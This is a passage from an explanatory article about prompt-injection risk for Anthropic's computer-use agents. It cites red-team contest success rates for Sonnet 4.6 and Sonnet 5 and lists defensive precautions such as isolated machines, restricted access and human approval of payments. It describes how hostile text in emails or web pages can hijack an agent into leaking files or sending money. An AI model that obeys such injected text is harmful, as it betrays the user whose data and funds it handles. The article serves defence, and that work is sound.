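The best support for this comes from a one-week contest in which Gray Swan paid expert red-teamers for successful attacks. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in the computer-use scenarios, compared with 0.07% for Sonnet 5. At 0.45%, the email in the example would hijack four or five agents out of a thousand, not 80. The contest had only three computer-use scenarios, though, so this rate may not apply to other tasks.

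The reply also has a weakness, because anyone can buy access to Sonnet 4.6 and practise attacks on it without the victim noticing. The attacker still wouldn't know the victim's instructions or harness, but many companies use agents for the same jobs, such as summarising an inbox.

The risk from an ordinary web page is probably lower than 8%, but that rate is too high to let Sonnet 4.6 work unsupervised in an account where it can send money or private files. The risk is much easier to accept if the model only reads public pages on an isolated machine, where a hijacked agent might produce a bad summary but has nothing valuable to steal.

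Better models may reduce the risk without ever removing it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Precautions

Anthropic has recommended four precautions since it released the first version of computer use in October 2024, when Willison quoted them. The precautions limit what a hijacked model can do, so they help even when the model fails to recognise an attack.

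- **Use a dedicated virtual machine.** A hijacked agent then can't reach the files and saved passwords on the user's own computer.
- **Limit access to sensitive data.** An agent can't leak a document that it can't open. For the supplier form described earlier, the agent needs the supplier's details but not the employee's inbox.
- **Restrict internet access to the sites the task needs.** For that form, these are the supplier's website, the company registry and the employer's own system. This makes it harder to send stolen data elsewhere, but an approved site can still contain hostile text, for instance in a customer review.
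- **Keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.** As with over-eager behaviour, the harness should hold back a payment or an outgoing email until someone approves it.

The second precaution often conflicts with the reason for using an agent. An agent that summarises email has to read private messages, and the attack may arrive in one of them. The developer can instead remove the agent's ability to send anything. It can still write a misleading summary, but it can't forward the inbox to a stranger.

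Developers should also check whether Anthropic's safeguards cover their product. Anthropic turns them on by default in many of its own agent products. It says the version released with Opus 4.6 raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use than the previous version, which gives developers less reason to switch them off.

Some companies are trying to make agents depend less on the model's judgement. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that controls how information flows through an agent. It is meant to block injected instructions with fixed rules, even when the model doesn't spot the attack.

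For most Sonnet 4.6 customers, the simplest improvement is to switch to the cheaper Sonnet 5, which did better in all of these tests. They would still need the other precautions, since the attacker reached four of its 14 goals against Sonnet 5 even with the safeguards on.
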